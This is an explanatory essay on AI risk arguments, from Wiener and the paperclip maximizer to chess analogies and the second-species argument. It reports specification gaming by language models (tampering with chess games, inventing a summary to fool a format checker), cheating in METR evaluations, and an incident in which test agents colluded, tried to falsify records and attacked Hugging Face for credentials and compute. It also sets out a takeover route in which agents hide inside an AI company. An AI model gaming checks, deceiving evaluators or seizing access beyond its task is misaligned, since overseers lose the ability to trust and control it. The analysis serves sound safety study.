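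Wiener also imagined a machine running a bottle factory for maximum output. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. He concluded that before starting a machine we can't easily interrupt, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a similar point with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found he could not eat.

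These wishes go wrong in different ways. The broom does the right job but doesn't stop, while Midas asks for far too much. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation when a factory accident kills his son. His wish was reasonable, and the harm came from the way the paw fulfilled it. The paw seems malicious, since there are many easier ways to get £200 to someone. Wiener also listed the genie of the *Arabian Nights* among his literal-minded servants, but that genie has simply vowed to kill the fisherman who frees him. A machine without malice would have no reason to prefer the harmful route, although it might have no reason to avoid it either. People rarely retell stories in which a wish is granted without trouble, so the number of tales about disastrous wishes doesn't show how often literal instructions end in disaster.

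The apprentice's master returns in time, and in Ovid's version of the Midas myth a god lets the king wash his gift away in a river. The story in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) has no such rescue. It describes a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI resists any attempt to change this goal, and turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) explains that the example works because people are very unlikely to build such an AI and have no strong feelings about paperclips, whereas they might about curing cancer or winning a war.

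In a common retelling, a factory owner asks an AI for paperclips and forgets to say how many. In Bostrom's version, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the goal system and end up with an AI whose goal is to make paperclips, which nobody asked for. Perfect understanding of instructions would prevent the factory owner's problem but not the programmers'.

In the same paper, Bostrom recommends building superintelligence as soon as possible, though with great care, because it could protect people from other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

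### What the paperclip story claims

The story combines three claims:

1. An AI of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal.
2. Almost any goal gives an AI reasons to stay in operation and acquire resources.
3. The AI has a single goal and pursues it without limit.

Bostrom (2012) defends claim 1 in *The Superintelligent Will*, where he calls it the orthogonality thesis. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which an agent can use for any end. The philosopher David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If he was right, an AI could learn everything there is to know about morality and still want only paperclips. Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on Hume being right, because even if some moral beliefs do motivate whoever holds them, a strong enough desire could override them, or a very intelligent AI might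 never form them. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain that will come on a future Tuesday, and who could be a brilliant planner even if we call him irrational.

The thesis also allows for a superintelligence that sincerely wants to help people. Wiener worried that a servant can't be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, and he supposed clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. Bostrom answered, in effect, that the slaves had human motives, which an AI need not have.

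Claim 1 is about what is possible, and Bostrom says in a footnote that it doesn't imply that giving an AI an arbitrary goal would be easy. *Arguing Orthogonality, published form* tries to bring the orthogonality thesis closer to practice by arguing that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with a very wide range of goals, and that the same holds for any superintelligence they could build. This argument doesn't settle which goals people will actually give AI.

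Bostrom thought that a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, would probably be easier to build into an AI than human values. This was a natural view when people expected programmers to write an AI's goals as code, since a short program can count paperclips but nobody knows how to write one that measures human welfare. The view is much less obviously right for a language model, which absorbs many human concerns from its training text before anyone gives it a task.

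He supports claim 2, which he calls instrumental convergence, by arguing that some things are useful whatever one wants. An AI won't make paperclips once someone has switched it off or changed its goal to making staples. More energy, better technology and sharper thinking would help it make more paperclips, and would also help an AI whose goal was to calculate pi. People might get in the way, and their bodies contain matter an AI could use.

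Claim 2 has exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others trust it to keep a bargain. It might also have no use for more intelligence, like the sea squirt, whose larva digests part of its own brain after settling on a rock. And gathering resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do it or that faces rivals of similar power. Claim 2 is therefore most convincing for an AI that is already too powerful for anyone to oppose effectively.

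Bostrom argues for only part of claim 3. If a spacecraft could copy itself, expansion through space would take very few resources, since one successful launch could eventually settle much of the universe. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the extra resources to defend it. But Bostrom assumes the single, fixed goal. In 2003 he wrote that humans have competing drives and may have no top goal, so his argument that an agent will protect its top goal need not apply to them. He said only that a superintelligence might be different. *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014) finds the same reliance on possibility in his later book, where he defends orthogonality by supposing that an AI *could* have stable and overwhelming final goals.

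Nick Bostrom recommended building AI with one explicit top goal, because a friendly AI of this kind would have no reason to stop being friendly. The paperclip maximiser is hard to correct because it also has one top goal and no reason to give it up.

### Changing the details

Hofstadter's advice to vary a story's details applies here, and Bostrom tried one variation by limiting the goal to 32 paperclips. Suppose an AI has made them and is 99% sure that it has succeeded, and that each time it checks them and fixes any faults, it halves the remaining chance of failure. With these invented figures, the $k$th check raises its chance of success by $0.01/2^k$, which shrinks but never reaches zero. If checking has no downside and the AI always takes the action with the highest expected success, it will keep checking for ever and gather resources to do so.

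Now suppose the AI treats each check as a drawback equal to losing a 0.001% chance of success. The ninth check gains about 0.002%, so the AI makes it, but the tenth would gain slightly less than 0.001%, so the AI stops. An AI that was content with being 99% sure would never have started checking. A limited goal therefore doesn't guarantee limited behaviour, but quite ordinary drawbacks can. The type of drawback matters, though, because an AI that stopped only to save electricity might start again when electricity became cheaper. An AI that counted harm to people as a drawback would have a reason to stop that didn't depend on prices.

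Giving the AI several goals makes it safer only if some of them protect people. An AI that wanted both paperclips and staples would be no safer than one that wanted only paperclips. Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book pointed out that human drives restrain one another, but most people's drives include some concern for others. If the AI also wanted its owners' approval, or disliked breaking rules, then converting the earth into factories would conflict with something it cared about. It might still do great harm if it cared about these things only slightly.

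The speed of AI progress makes a larger difference. Bostrom thought that AI might go from roughly human level to superintelligence within days, and that the first superintelligence might have no rivals. If companies instead release gradually improving systems over many years, a system with a strange goal has to act while people and other systems can still stop it. People would also have time to notice problems and correct them, as the owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have done by checking his sales figures every week.

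Slow deployment makes the story much less convincing, but only for faults that people notice. Bostrom describes an AI that cooperates while cooperation is the best way to calculate more digits of pi, then turns on people when it expects to do better without them. Until then, its behaviour would look just like a safe system's, even over many years.

### A servant that understands

Language models lack the literal-mindedness that Wiener noticed in the servants in these tales. If a manager asks a chatbot how to make the office as quiet as possible, it will suggest carpets and headphones, not dismissing the staff. It has learned from enough human writing to fill in most of what the manager left out. This is a good objection to the stories of the broom and King Midas, which depend on a servant with enormous power and very little understanding. Bostrom himself suggested that a superintelligence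 could help people work out "the real intention of our request".

The usual reply is that a system can understand an intention without being motivated by it, just as biologists understand genetic fitness but use contraception. This reply follows from the orthogonality thesis and, like the thesis, shows only that such a separation is possible. Developers train language models to act on what users mean, and the models usually do. If that training works well enough, nobody has to write a perfect wish, and the problem becomes much easier than the one Midas faced.

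### Models that cheat on tests

Experiments can test how often models understand an intention and ignore it, and specification gaming provides some of the evidence. In 2025, Palisade Research reported that language models told to win a game of chess sometimes tampered with the game instead of outplaying their opponent. The instruction resembles a careless wish because it named the result but omitted the obvious condition that the model should play fairly. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about chess, so they are unlikely to have misunderstood what winning means.

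Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, considered the chess study too narrow because it used a single toy setting. They built eight settings in which a model could score well by doing something its developers or users did not intend. In one, a customer-service agent could withhold a rating link from angry customers. In another, a sales assistant could reach its quota by recording invalid sales. In a third, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was missing. Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented a summary after seeing that the scoring program checked only the format.

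Every leading model the researchers tested gamed the task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least often. These rates don't show how often models cheat in ordinary use, because the researchers designed each setting to contain an opportunity to cheat.

Explicitly telling models not to exploit a particular feature of the setting made the cheating much less common but did not eliminate it. The large reduction suggests that unclear instructions explain some of the cheating. The cheating that remained supports the reply about motivation, because a clear instruction should have stopped models that had merely misread the task.

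The same study compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewards them for solving problems, mostly in mathematics and coding. In every pair, the trained model gamed its tasks more often, by between 32% and 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the models struggled before the training to get far enough to cheat. But the pattern suggests that training that rewards scores teaches models to pursue scores. That is a much more ordinary way to acquire a goal than in the paperclip story, where the goal is random.

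Cheating has also become a problem for people who measure what AI can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test or uses methods the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with its standard setup, and the time horizon estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

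| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The evaluators are in something like Midas's position, because they wanted to know how capable the model was and got a number that partly reflects how well it cheats.

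METR took some comfort from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. It added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it makes the number of visible incidents hard to use as evidence. The number would probably fall whether models became safer or better at hiding, so a fall might have a likelihood ratio close to 1 unless someone could check how good the monitoring was.

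### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened from the agents' messages and reasoning.

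Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of mistakes in the test. They soon worked out how to produce the correct code for any task without breaking into the program. A literal-minded genie would have submitted the code and stopped. But the agents had read a paper about the test and expected a scorer to check their records to see whether they had used the intended flaw. So they looked for ways to falsify the records or fool the scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version had no such check, so they could have got full marks by submitting the code.

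These agents understood more about the test's purpose than the scorer could measure, and they used that understanding to plan a more elaborate deception. They also wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Such reasoning may not fully explain what drives a model, but it makes a simple misunderstanding very unlikely. Of these cases, this one best supports the reply that a system can understand an intention without being motivated to follow it.

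It also supports claim 2. The agents acquired login details, outside computing power and internet access, which would have been useful for many other goals. They were less consistent about preserving themselves. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own tasks so that others could learn from the results. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget. Bostrom had suggested in 2012 that software agents might care less about the survival of one copy than about the continuity of their goals. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", which is a different explanation that the paperclip story would not lead anyone to expect.

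The agents were trying both to pass a test and to help one another, and these aims sometimes conflicted, so the incident doesn't show the unlimited pursuit of a single goal. One agent dropped a risky experiment on the scorer because the likely benefit was too small to justify the danger to its own task. The same kind of drawback would stop the AI with 32 paperclips from checking them for ever. Another agent, which had directed much of the work, seemed to give up on the attack when it proved unhelpful, although its record ends shortly afterwards and it may instead have run out of budget.

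The incident also does not show that the agents would have stopped by themselves. The main coordinators of the attack had all stopped running by early 12 July, probably because something outside their control shut them down, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

Over 90% of the 533 agents that had spent at least four hours on the message board before the attack joined in. The attackers were at most a few per cent of all the agents that OpenAI launched, but many of the others may never have found the board. The report's online version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, mentions one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. A reader asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it.

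Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected to find that the agents were stealing answers. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was judging how much further AI behaviour would have to change in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, not giving a probability of takeover, and no measure of that distance exists. In the route to takeover she considers plausible, agents hide a lasting presence inside an AI company, recruit later models, and eventually control the company's work.

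Her readers disagreed about how to interpret the agents' behaviour. One thought that tampering with records was more threatening than "the old paperclip example" because it suggested greater awareness. Another wondered whether the agents were just trying very hard to complete their task and had found concealment useful. This simpler explanation is close to Bostrom's claim 2 and doesn't require an AI to care about only one thing. Cotra's route to takeover would still depend on agents that keep working towards some shared aim long after a test is over. The investigation covered only a few days of one test, and it did not examine how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances.

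## The chess engine that cannot be predicted but wins

An AI with unintended goals can do great harm only if people fail to stop it. Many people expect that they would stop it, because every takeover plan they can think of has an obvious flaw. The usual reply compares humanity with a novice playing against a chess engine, a program that chooses chess moves. The novice can predict with great confidence that the engine will win, even without being able to predict its moves, since anyone who could do that would play as well as the engine. So our inability to describe how a superintelligence would defeat humanity is no reason to doubt that it could.

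### Knowing the destination but not the route

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asked what he meant by calling the former world champion Garry Kasparov a better player than "Mr. G", a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky played too badly to tell their moves apart. In any position he would guess the same move for both of them, the one that looked best to him. He could still predict that their game would end in one of the vast number of positions where Kasparov has won. The more probability he put on those positions, the better he judged Kasparov to be.

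He also imagined riding to the airport through an unfamiliar city with a friend at the wheel. He can't predict a single turn, but he is sure they will arrive. To be sure, he has to know that the friend wants to get there, plans well enough to do it, and knows the city.

One reader objected that a pinball also bounces unpredictably, yet everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. But the ball stops somewhere else if somebody plugs the hole, whereas a driver who meets a closed road takes another to the same destination. People who accept the chess argument expect an AI to adapt in the same way, so finding the flaw in one takeover plan doesn't reassure them. Even an excellent driver can't get through if a flood cuts every road, though, so the argument also needs some reason to think that a workable plan exists.

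In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares likewise separate the outcome from how it comes about. The middle part of the book tells a specific story of how disaster might happen. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, they present this story only as an example, because nobody can know for sure.

The passenger knows where the driver wants to go, whereas the book argues that nobody can know what a superintelligence will want. The two ideas fit together only if we add Bostrom's claim that almost any goal gives an AI reasons to acquire resources. The prediction is then that the AI will get control of what it needs, whatever its goal. The chess argument therefore has the same exceptions as Bostrom's claim, such as an AI that faces rivals of similar power.

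### How much a rating advantage guarantees

Chess organisations measure skill with Elo ratings, which they calculate from the results of games. If one player's rating is $d$ points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating advantage | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
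| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |
| 1,200 | 0.999 |

Every extra 400 points in the rating gap multiplies the ratio between the two players' expected scores by ten. If Kasparov outrated Mr. G by 200 points, he would average about three-quarters of a point per game and many games would be draws, so predicting that he would win a particular game would be fairly risky. A novice can much more safely predict that an engine will beat them, because the rating gap is much larger.

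Upsets happen even when the rating gap is very large. ChessBase's *The 1858-Rated Kid Who Beat a Super-GM* (2026) reports that a young Thai player, Pakornnarong Liukasemsarn, defeated the grandmaster Andrey Esipenko. "Super-GM" usually means a grandmaster who has been rated above 2700. The Elo formula gives a player rated 1858 an expected score of about 0.008 against a 2700 player, or roughly one win in 130 games if none were drawn. Young players often improve faster than their ratings do, so his real chances were probably better.

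Nobody can use the formula to predict a winner until someone has worked out $d$ from actual results. People trust it because thousands of recorded games show how often stronger players beat weaker ones. As another of Yudkowsky's readers observed, we can predict that Kasparov will beat ordinary masters because his record shows that he can. We have no record of superintelligences competing against humanity, so we have no value of $d$ to put into the formula.

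Comparing an engine's rating with a person's needs care even in chess. Ratings are meaningful only within a pool of players who have played one another, directly or through common opponents. With 300 points added to every engine's rating, the rating formula would predict the same scores between engines but quite different scores between engines and people.

Rating scales also differ between pools of human players. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), by the developers of the open-source engine Leela Chess Zero, rates one version of the engine from a single set of blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes. The rating is 2582 on the blitz scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, but 3036 on Chess.com's scale. Someone who confused the two scales would think the engine had a 454-point advantage over an equal opponent and would expect it to score 0.93 per game instead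 of 0.5.

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100, while the engine Stockfish was rated 3549. The Elo formula puts titotal's chance of winning at 1 in 1.3 million. But nobody has played 1.3 million such games to check, and titotal thought the true chance was roughly that of stumbling on a bug in Stockfish's code.

### What chess leaves out

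A chess engine can't go outside the rules. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) notes that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and knock the board over. More general systems are less restricted. *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that some language models have cheated at chess by getting help from Stockfish while playing against it. People can also ignore the rules, by unplugging the computer or refusing to let it play.

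Both chess players can see the whole board, but in a real conflict each side would have secrets. Secrecy would help an AI that was good at deception. However, the AI would also lack some important information, such as whether anyone was recording its messages, and it couldn't always work this out by thinking harder.

In *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, titotal discusses AlphaZero, a chess engine that learned without studying any human games. He would bet his life savings that it could win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, choosing their moves together, won one. Nobody has tried this, but it is easy to believe, because a team of grandmasters still makes only one move at a time. In a real conflict, a million people can do different things at once, and some of them may have AI systems of their own. titotal suggests that people working with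 a less intelligent but more controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent rogue one.

Chess players' interests are also completely opposed, since their scores always add up to 1. People and an AI, by contrast, might both do better by bargaining than by fighting, especially if a fight could destroy the computers the AI runs on. Such a bargain might not last, though, because the AI might become strong enough to break it.

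Finally, a chess engine can easily practise, losing a million games against itself and improving as a result. An AI can rehearse a takeover of the world only in simulations, which may be wrong, and a failed real attempt would put everyone on guard. People can't rehearse their defence either, although they can run smaller tests.

### Taking pieces away from the engine

Both sides start a chess game with the same pieces, whereas an AI would start without an army or land, on computers that belong to somebody else. Chess players have long made games between unequal players interesting by having the stronger player give "odds", which means starting without some pieces.

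Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He thought the details of the fight didn't matter, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent". To test this, titotal removed pieces from Stockfish's side. Stockfish won only one game in ten without its queen, and about half without its two bishops. When it was missing one rook, it first lost after about 50 games, and when it was missing one knight, it won every game.

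titotal's method was to avoid serious mistakes and exchange pieces whenever possible. Players usually count a queen as worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3, and a pawn 1. At queen odds, titotal started with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and would leave Stockfish with fewer ways to set traps.

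But Stockfish isn't very good at giving odds. It evaluates its moves against strong replies, so it gives little weight to a trap that a strong player would avoid. Leela's developers have since trained versions of their engine specifically for odds games, using opponents that imitate human play. These versions avoid exchanges and keep the position complicated, even if that means giving up more material. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that in odds chess, playing the best moves matters much less than creating and maintaining tension.

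This made a large difference. An earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, had won only three games, drawn eight and lost ten when it started without a knight against grandmasters (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games*). *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* reports that Leela started without a rook against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best blitz players, and still won the match by 9.5 to 4.5.

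Online results may overstate Leela's strength, however. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* suggests that people who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who keep losing stay interested and keep playing. Online players may also copy Leela's fast play and make more mistakes than they would against a person.

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes a better test, with scheduled games and prize money for the humans. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played several games at once. Leela played 31 games without a rook, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5, for an average score of 0.71. That score corresponds to an Elo advantage of 155 points over opponents whose average rating was 2166, so Leela performed like a player rated 2321. With only 31 games, chance could easily have moved that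 figure by 100 points in either direction.

The humans who won had to play extremely well. Everyone who beat Leela at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with accuracies of 90–92%. From these games and others, the developers estimated how strong a person must be to score 50% against Leela.

| Leela starts without | Speed of the human's play | Strength needed for an even score |
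|---|---|---|
| A knight | Slow | About 2600, a strong grandmaster |
| A rook | Slow | About 2400, an international master |
| Two knights | Slow | About 2000 |
| A queen | Blitz | Close to an international master |

titotal, at about 1100, had beaten Stockfish easily at queen odds. Some of the difference must come from the time limit, but much of it comes from Leela's skill at exploiting human mistakes. Anyone who had used the Stockfish games to decide how large an advantage was safe would have been badly wrong.

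Humans do much better against the engine when they have more time to think. In blitz games at rook odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, Leela won 39, drew 11 and lost 9, for a rating of 2909. That is almost 600 points higher than its rating in Jerusalem, where its opponents had much longer to think. If the same is true outside chess, people would have a better chance in a slow conflict than in a sudden one.

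Skill still cannot overcome every handicap. In early 2026, Leela's developers offered $300 to the first titled player to win more than half the points in 30 blitz games when Leela gave up its queen in return for a knight. Several grandmasters failed, but Jeffery Xiong, rated over 2700 at blitz, won 20 to 14. With larger handicaps, even beginners can win. One commenter on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, who had played about 15 ordinary games in their life, beat Leela when it started without bishops or knights.

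So titotal was right that a large enough advantage in resources defeats any level of skill, but the experiment greatly underestimated how large that advantage may need to be. The size needed also depends on who has the advantage. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, 600 to someone rated 1800, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake anyway. Humanity's factories and armies might be worth a lot against an AI if governments used them quickly and together, and much less if they didn't. We can't learn from chess whether we would be more like Xiong or the eight-year-old, or what would correspond to a queen. titotal thinks the equivalent of a queen would have to be far more than 30% more people, since human generals have won battles against much larger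 armies.

### Things that no intelligence can predict

Nothing moves on a chessboard unless a player moves it, so an engine can look far ahead. In titotal's games, Stockfish calculated to a depth of 22 moves. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue that much of the world isn't like this, and that some things would remain unpredictable even to an AI with unlimited computing power.

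Their main example is chaos, where tiny errors grow exponentially. Suppose that each bounce of a pinball multiplies the error in its predicted position by ten. This figure is invented, but it makes the arithmetic easy. If the initial error is $\varepsilon_0$, the error after $n$ bounces is

$$\varepsilon_n = \varepsilon_0 \times 10^n$$

Someone who knows the ball's starting position to within a ten-thousandth of a centimetre will be wrong about its position by a centimetre after four bounces. Measuring the start 100 times more accurately lets them predict only two more bounces. Predicting 20 would require an initial error of $10^{-20}$ centimetres, and an atom is about $10^{-8}$ centimetres across. Heninger and Johnson point out that quantum mechanics makes some uncertainty at the atomic scale unavoidable, so a more intelligent observer would soon face the same limit as everyone else.

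Other things are unpredictable because nobody has measured them. An AI might design a weapon that should work according to the scientific literature, then find that the literature had left something out. It would need to do experiments, which take time and may attract attention.

A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* replied that an AI good at planning would choose plans that didn't rely on predicting unpredictable things. A skilled pinball player, for example, can't predict 20 bounces either, but keeps the ball in play by watching it and using the flippers at the right moment. Chaos is a serious obstacle to a long plan that has to work without corrections, but a much smaller one to an AI that can watch what happens and adjust. However, each adjustment gives people another chance to notice the AI.

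An AI also doesn't need to be perfect to win. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* describes drawn positions that Stockfish evaluates as winning because it has extra material. Stockfish still easily beats every human player. This example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a few weaknesses would make an AI harmless, though people might be able to exploit those weaknesses if they found them in time.

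### More moves, and more time to prepare

Defenders of the chess argument say that most of these differences make the real situation worse for humanity. A chess player typically has a few dozen legal moves to choose from, whereas an AI could invent a technology, impersonate an official, bribe someone or turn two governments against each other. titotal agrees that secret information, new technology and betrayal all favour the more intelligent side. In many strategy video games, the computer gets far more resources than the player at higher difficulty levels, and good players still reliably beat it.

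I would expect this reply to be right about surprise.

When more moves are possible, there are more that nobody will think of in advance. But people also have more moves available, and an unexpected plan can still fail.

The other reply is that an intelligent AI wouldn't start a fight while it was weak. One commenter on *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* argued that a clever side with few resources should cooperate, make allies, hide and gather resources in secret. Chess has no equivalent, because the game starts whether or not the weaker side is ready. On this view, a story in which an AI goes to war against all the world's armies is implausible, since even a person in its place would know not to.

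titotal's optimism mostly concerns an AI that people discover early, so a lot depends on whether they would. Several readers answered that detecting deception is itself a battle of wits, which the AI would win. That may be true of an AI that is already superintelligent, but its less capable predecessors would have to hide their intentions too, and they would be worse at it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did gather login details and computing power that nobody had given them, but they left extensive records and were locked out within days.

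### How far the example should move an estimate

Suppose someone tries to think of a way for an AI to defeat humanity and can't. A chess novice would struggle to explain how Stockfish will win from the normal starting position, even though it almost certainly will. The novice would have the same difficulty if Stockfish had only a king and couldn't win. Failing to find a winning plan is therefore about equally likely whether or not one exists, so the failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change anyone's estimate of whether an AI could defeat humanity.

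The failure means more when someone can check every option. The beginner who beat Leela exchanged pieces until it had only a few possible moves, then made sure that none of them was dangerous. Engineers might do something similar for an AI with very limited access to the outside world, but nobody can do it for an AI free to act across the whole economy.

The chess example removes a bad reason for confidence and shows that outcomes can be easier to predict than the methods that produce them. It doesn't show that there will be a contest between people and AI, or that the AI will have a decisive advantage if there is one. Defining a superintelligence as something that outperforms people at practically everything, including conflict, doesn't settle these questions, because we would still need to know whether anyone will build such a thing and how few resources it will start with.

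Some invented figures show how much the chess argument could change an estimate of the risk. Suppose someone gives a 20% chance to a serious contest between people and a powerful AI, and a 30% chance that the AI would then be skilled enough to overcome its lack of resources. Because they can't imagine how such an AI would win, they give it only a 50% chance of winning. Their overall estimate is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 3%. If the chess argument persuades them to raise the last figure to 99%, the total rises to just under 6%. Raising it much further would take evidence about the other two figures, which chess games can't provide.

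## Humans, gorillas and the arrival of a more intelligent species

Chess games can't show whether armies and factories would protect people from a more intelligent opponent that starts with neither. Human history looks like a closer case, because humans were once rare animals with stone tools and now decide how much forest is left for gorillas. People who make the second species argument predict from this history that a more intelligent AI would end up deciding what happens to humans.

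### From gorillas to machines

Bostrom used the comparison to introduce *Superintelligence* (2014). Other animals have stronger muscles or sharper claws, according to the Oxford Martin School's page on the book, "but we have cleverer brains", so the fate of gorillas depends more on people than on gorillas. If machines surpassed us in general intelligence, our fate would depend on them in the same way. Russell named this "the gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted by Scott Emmons, he notes that about ten million years ago the ancestors of gorillas accidentally started the lineage that led to humans, and that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, introduced the name "second species argument" in *AGI safety from first principles* (2020).

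AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets the argument out in four steps, roughly as follows:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because they think and coordinate better.
2. If another species appeared that did these things better than humans, it would dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. So AI will dominate humans.

One species dominates another, in this sense, if it usually gets its way when the two need the same land or resources.

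Several people who use the argument admit that it is loose. Carlsmith calls it "suggestive, but far from airtight" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). In 2024 remarks quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, he says he likes it as an intuition pump and often uses it when he has only two sentences to explain AI risk. His short version is "Chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans." He bases his estimate of the risk on a separate argument with six premises.

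Ngo also replaces the short version with a defence of four claims: people will build AIs much more intelligent than themselves, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, the goals will conflict with ours, and the AIs will gain control of humanity's future. He is most confident of the claim about intelligence and least confident of the one about autonomous agents. The gorilla comparison makes this weak point easy to miss, because nobody has to argue that an animal species acts on its own behalf.

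### Brains or culture

AI Impacts lists an objection to step 1, that humans may dominate because they can store and pass on information through culture and artefacts, rather than because of individual intelligence. Carlsmith points out that an uneducated human on their own would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. He cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who has written about how badly people cope without knowledge learned from others.

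The dates fit this objection. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, puts the origin of *Homo sapiens* at about 300,000 years ago and the start of farming about 290,000 years later. If intelligent brains were enough for dominance, it is hard to see why people took so long to build cities and mines. Hunters didn't need cities to wipe out other animals, though, so fairly modest shared knowledge may have been enough for that.

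One reply is that culture is how human intelligence produced dominance. Chimpanzees also live in groups and learn from one another, but they haven't accumulated nearly as much knowledge over many generations. The ability to accumulate knowledge this way is at least partly mental. AI Impacts' version of step 1 mentions coordination as well as thinking, so it already allows for the role of culture.

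Another reply is that AI systems won't have to build a culture from scratch. They learn from human writing, and as Carlsmith notes, people can copy them and transfer information between them much more easily than between brains. Ngo expects learning among many AIs to be important in the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. If shared knowledge is the source of power, a million copies of a system that each learn whatever any one learns could be more powerful than a single brilliant machine.

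But people would still have their culture. Gorillas never had access to human knowledge, whereas humans and AI systems would draw on much the same knowledge. A lot of it exists only in power stations, supply chains and the habits of the people who run them, all of which depend on humans for now. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but anyone who accepts the objection should pay less attention to how intelligent an AI is and more to what it has access to.

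### Elephants, beetles and brain size

A species can be much more intelligent than another without dominating it. Nobody would say that elephants dominate beetles, for example. Carlsmith makes the same point with chimpanzees, which are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice. Similarly, a calculator is better than any human at arithmetic, but it doesn't dominate humans.

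Defenders of the analogy can answer that intelligence leads to dominance only above a threshold, where a species can invent tools, plan years ahead and pass on what it learns, and so take over places it never evolved to live in. Extra intelligence below that threshold just makes an animal better at its existing way of life. Only humans have crossed the threshold, which would explain why elephants and chimpanzees haven't become dominant too.

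The threshold makes step 1 more plausible but step 2 less so. If AI crosses it, humans will already have done so, whereas gorillas had not when humans arrived. The closest example of two species meeting after both had crossed it may be humans and Neanderthals. Bostrom mentioned Neanderthals in 2015 when he asked why no other species had managed to switch humanity off. Neanderthals died out, but researchers still disagree about why, and many people alive today carry some of their genes. One disputed case is a poor basis for a general rule about what happens when the less intelligent side can also plan and invent.

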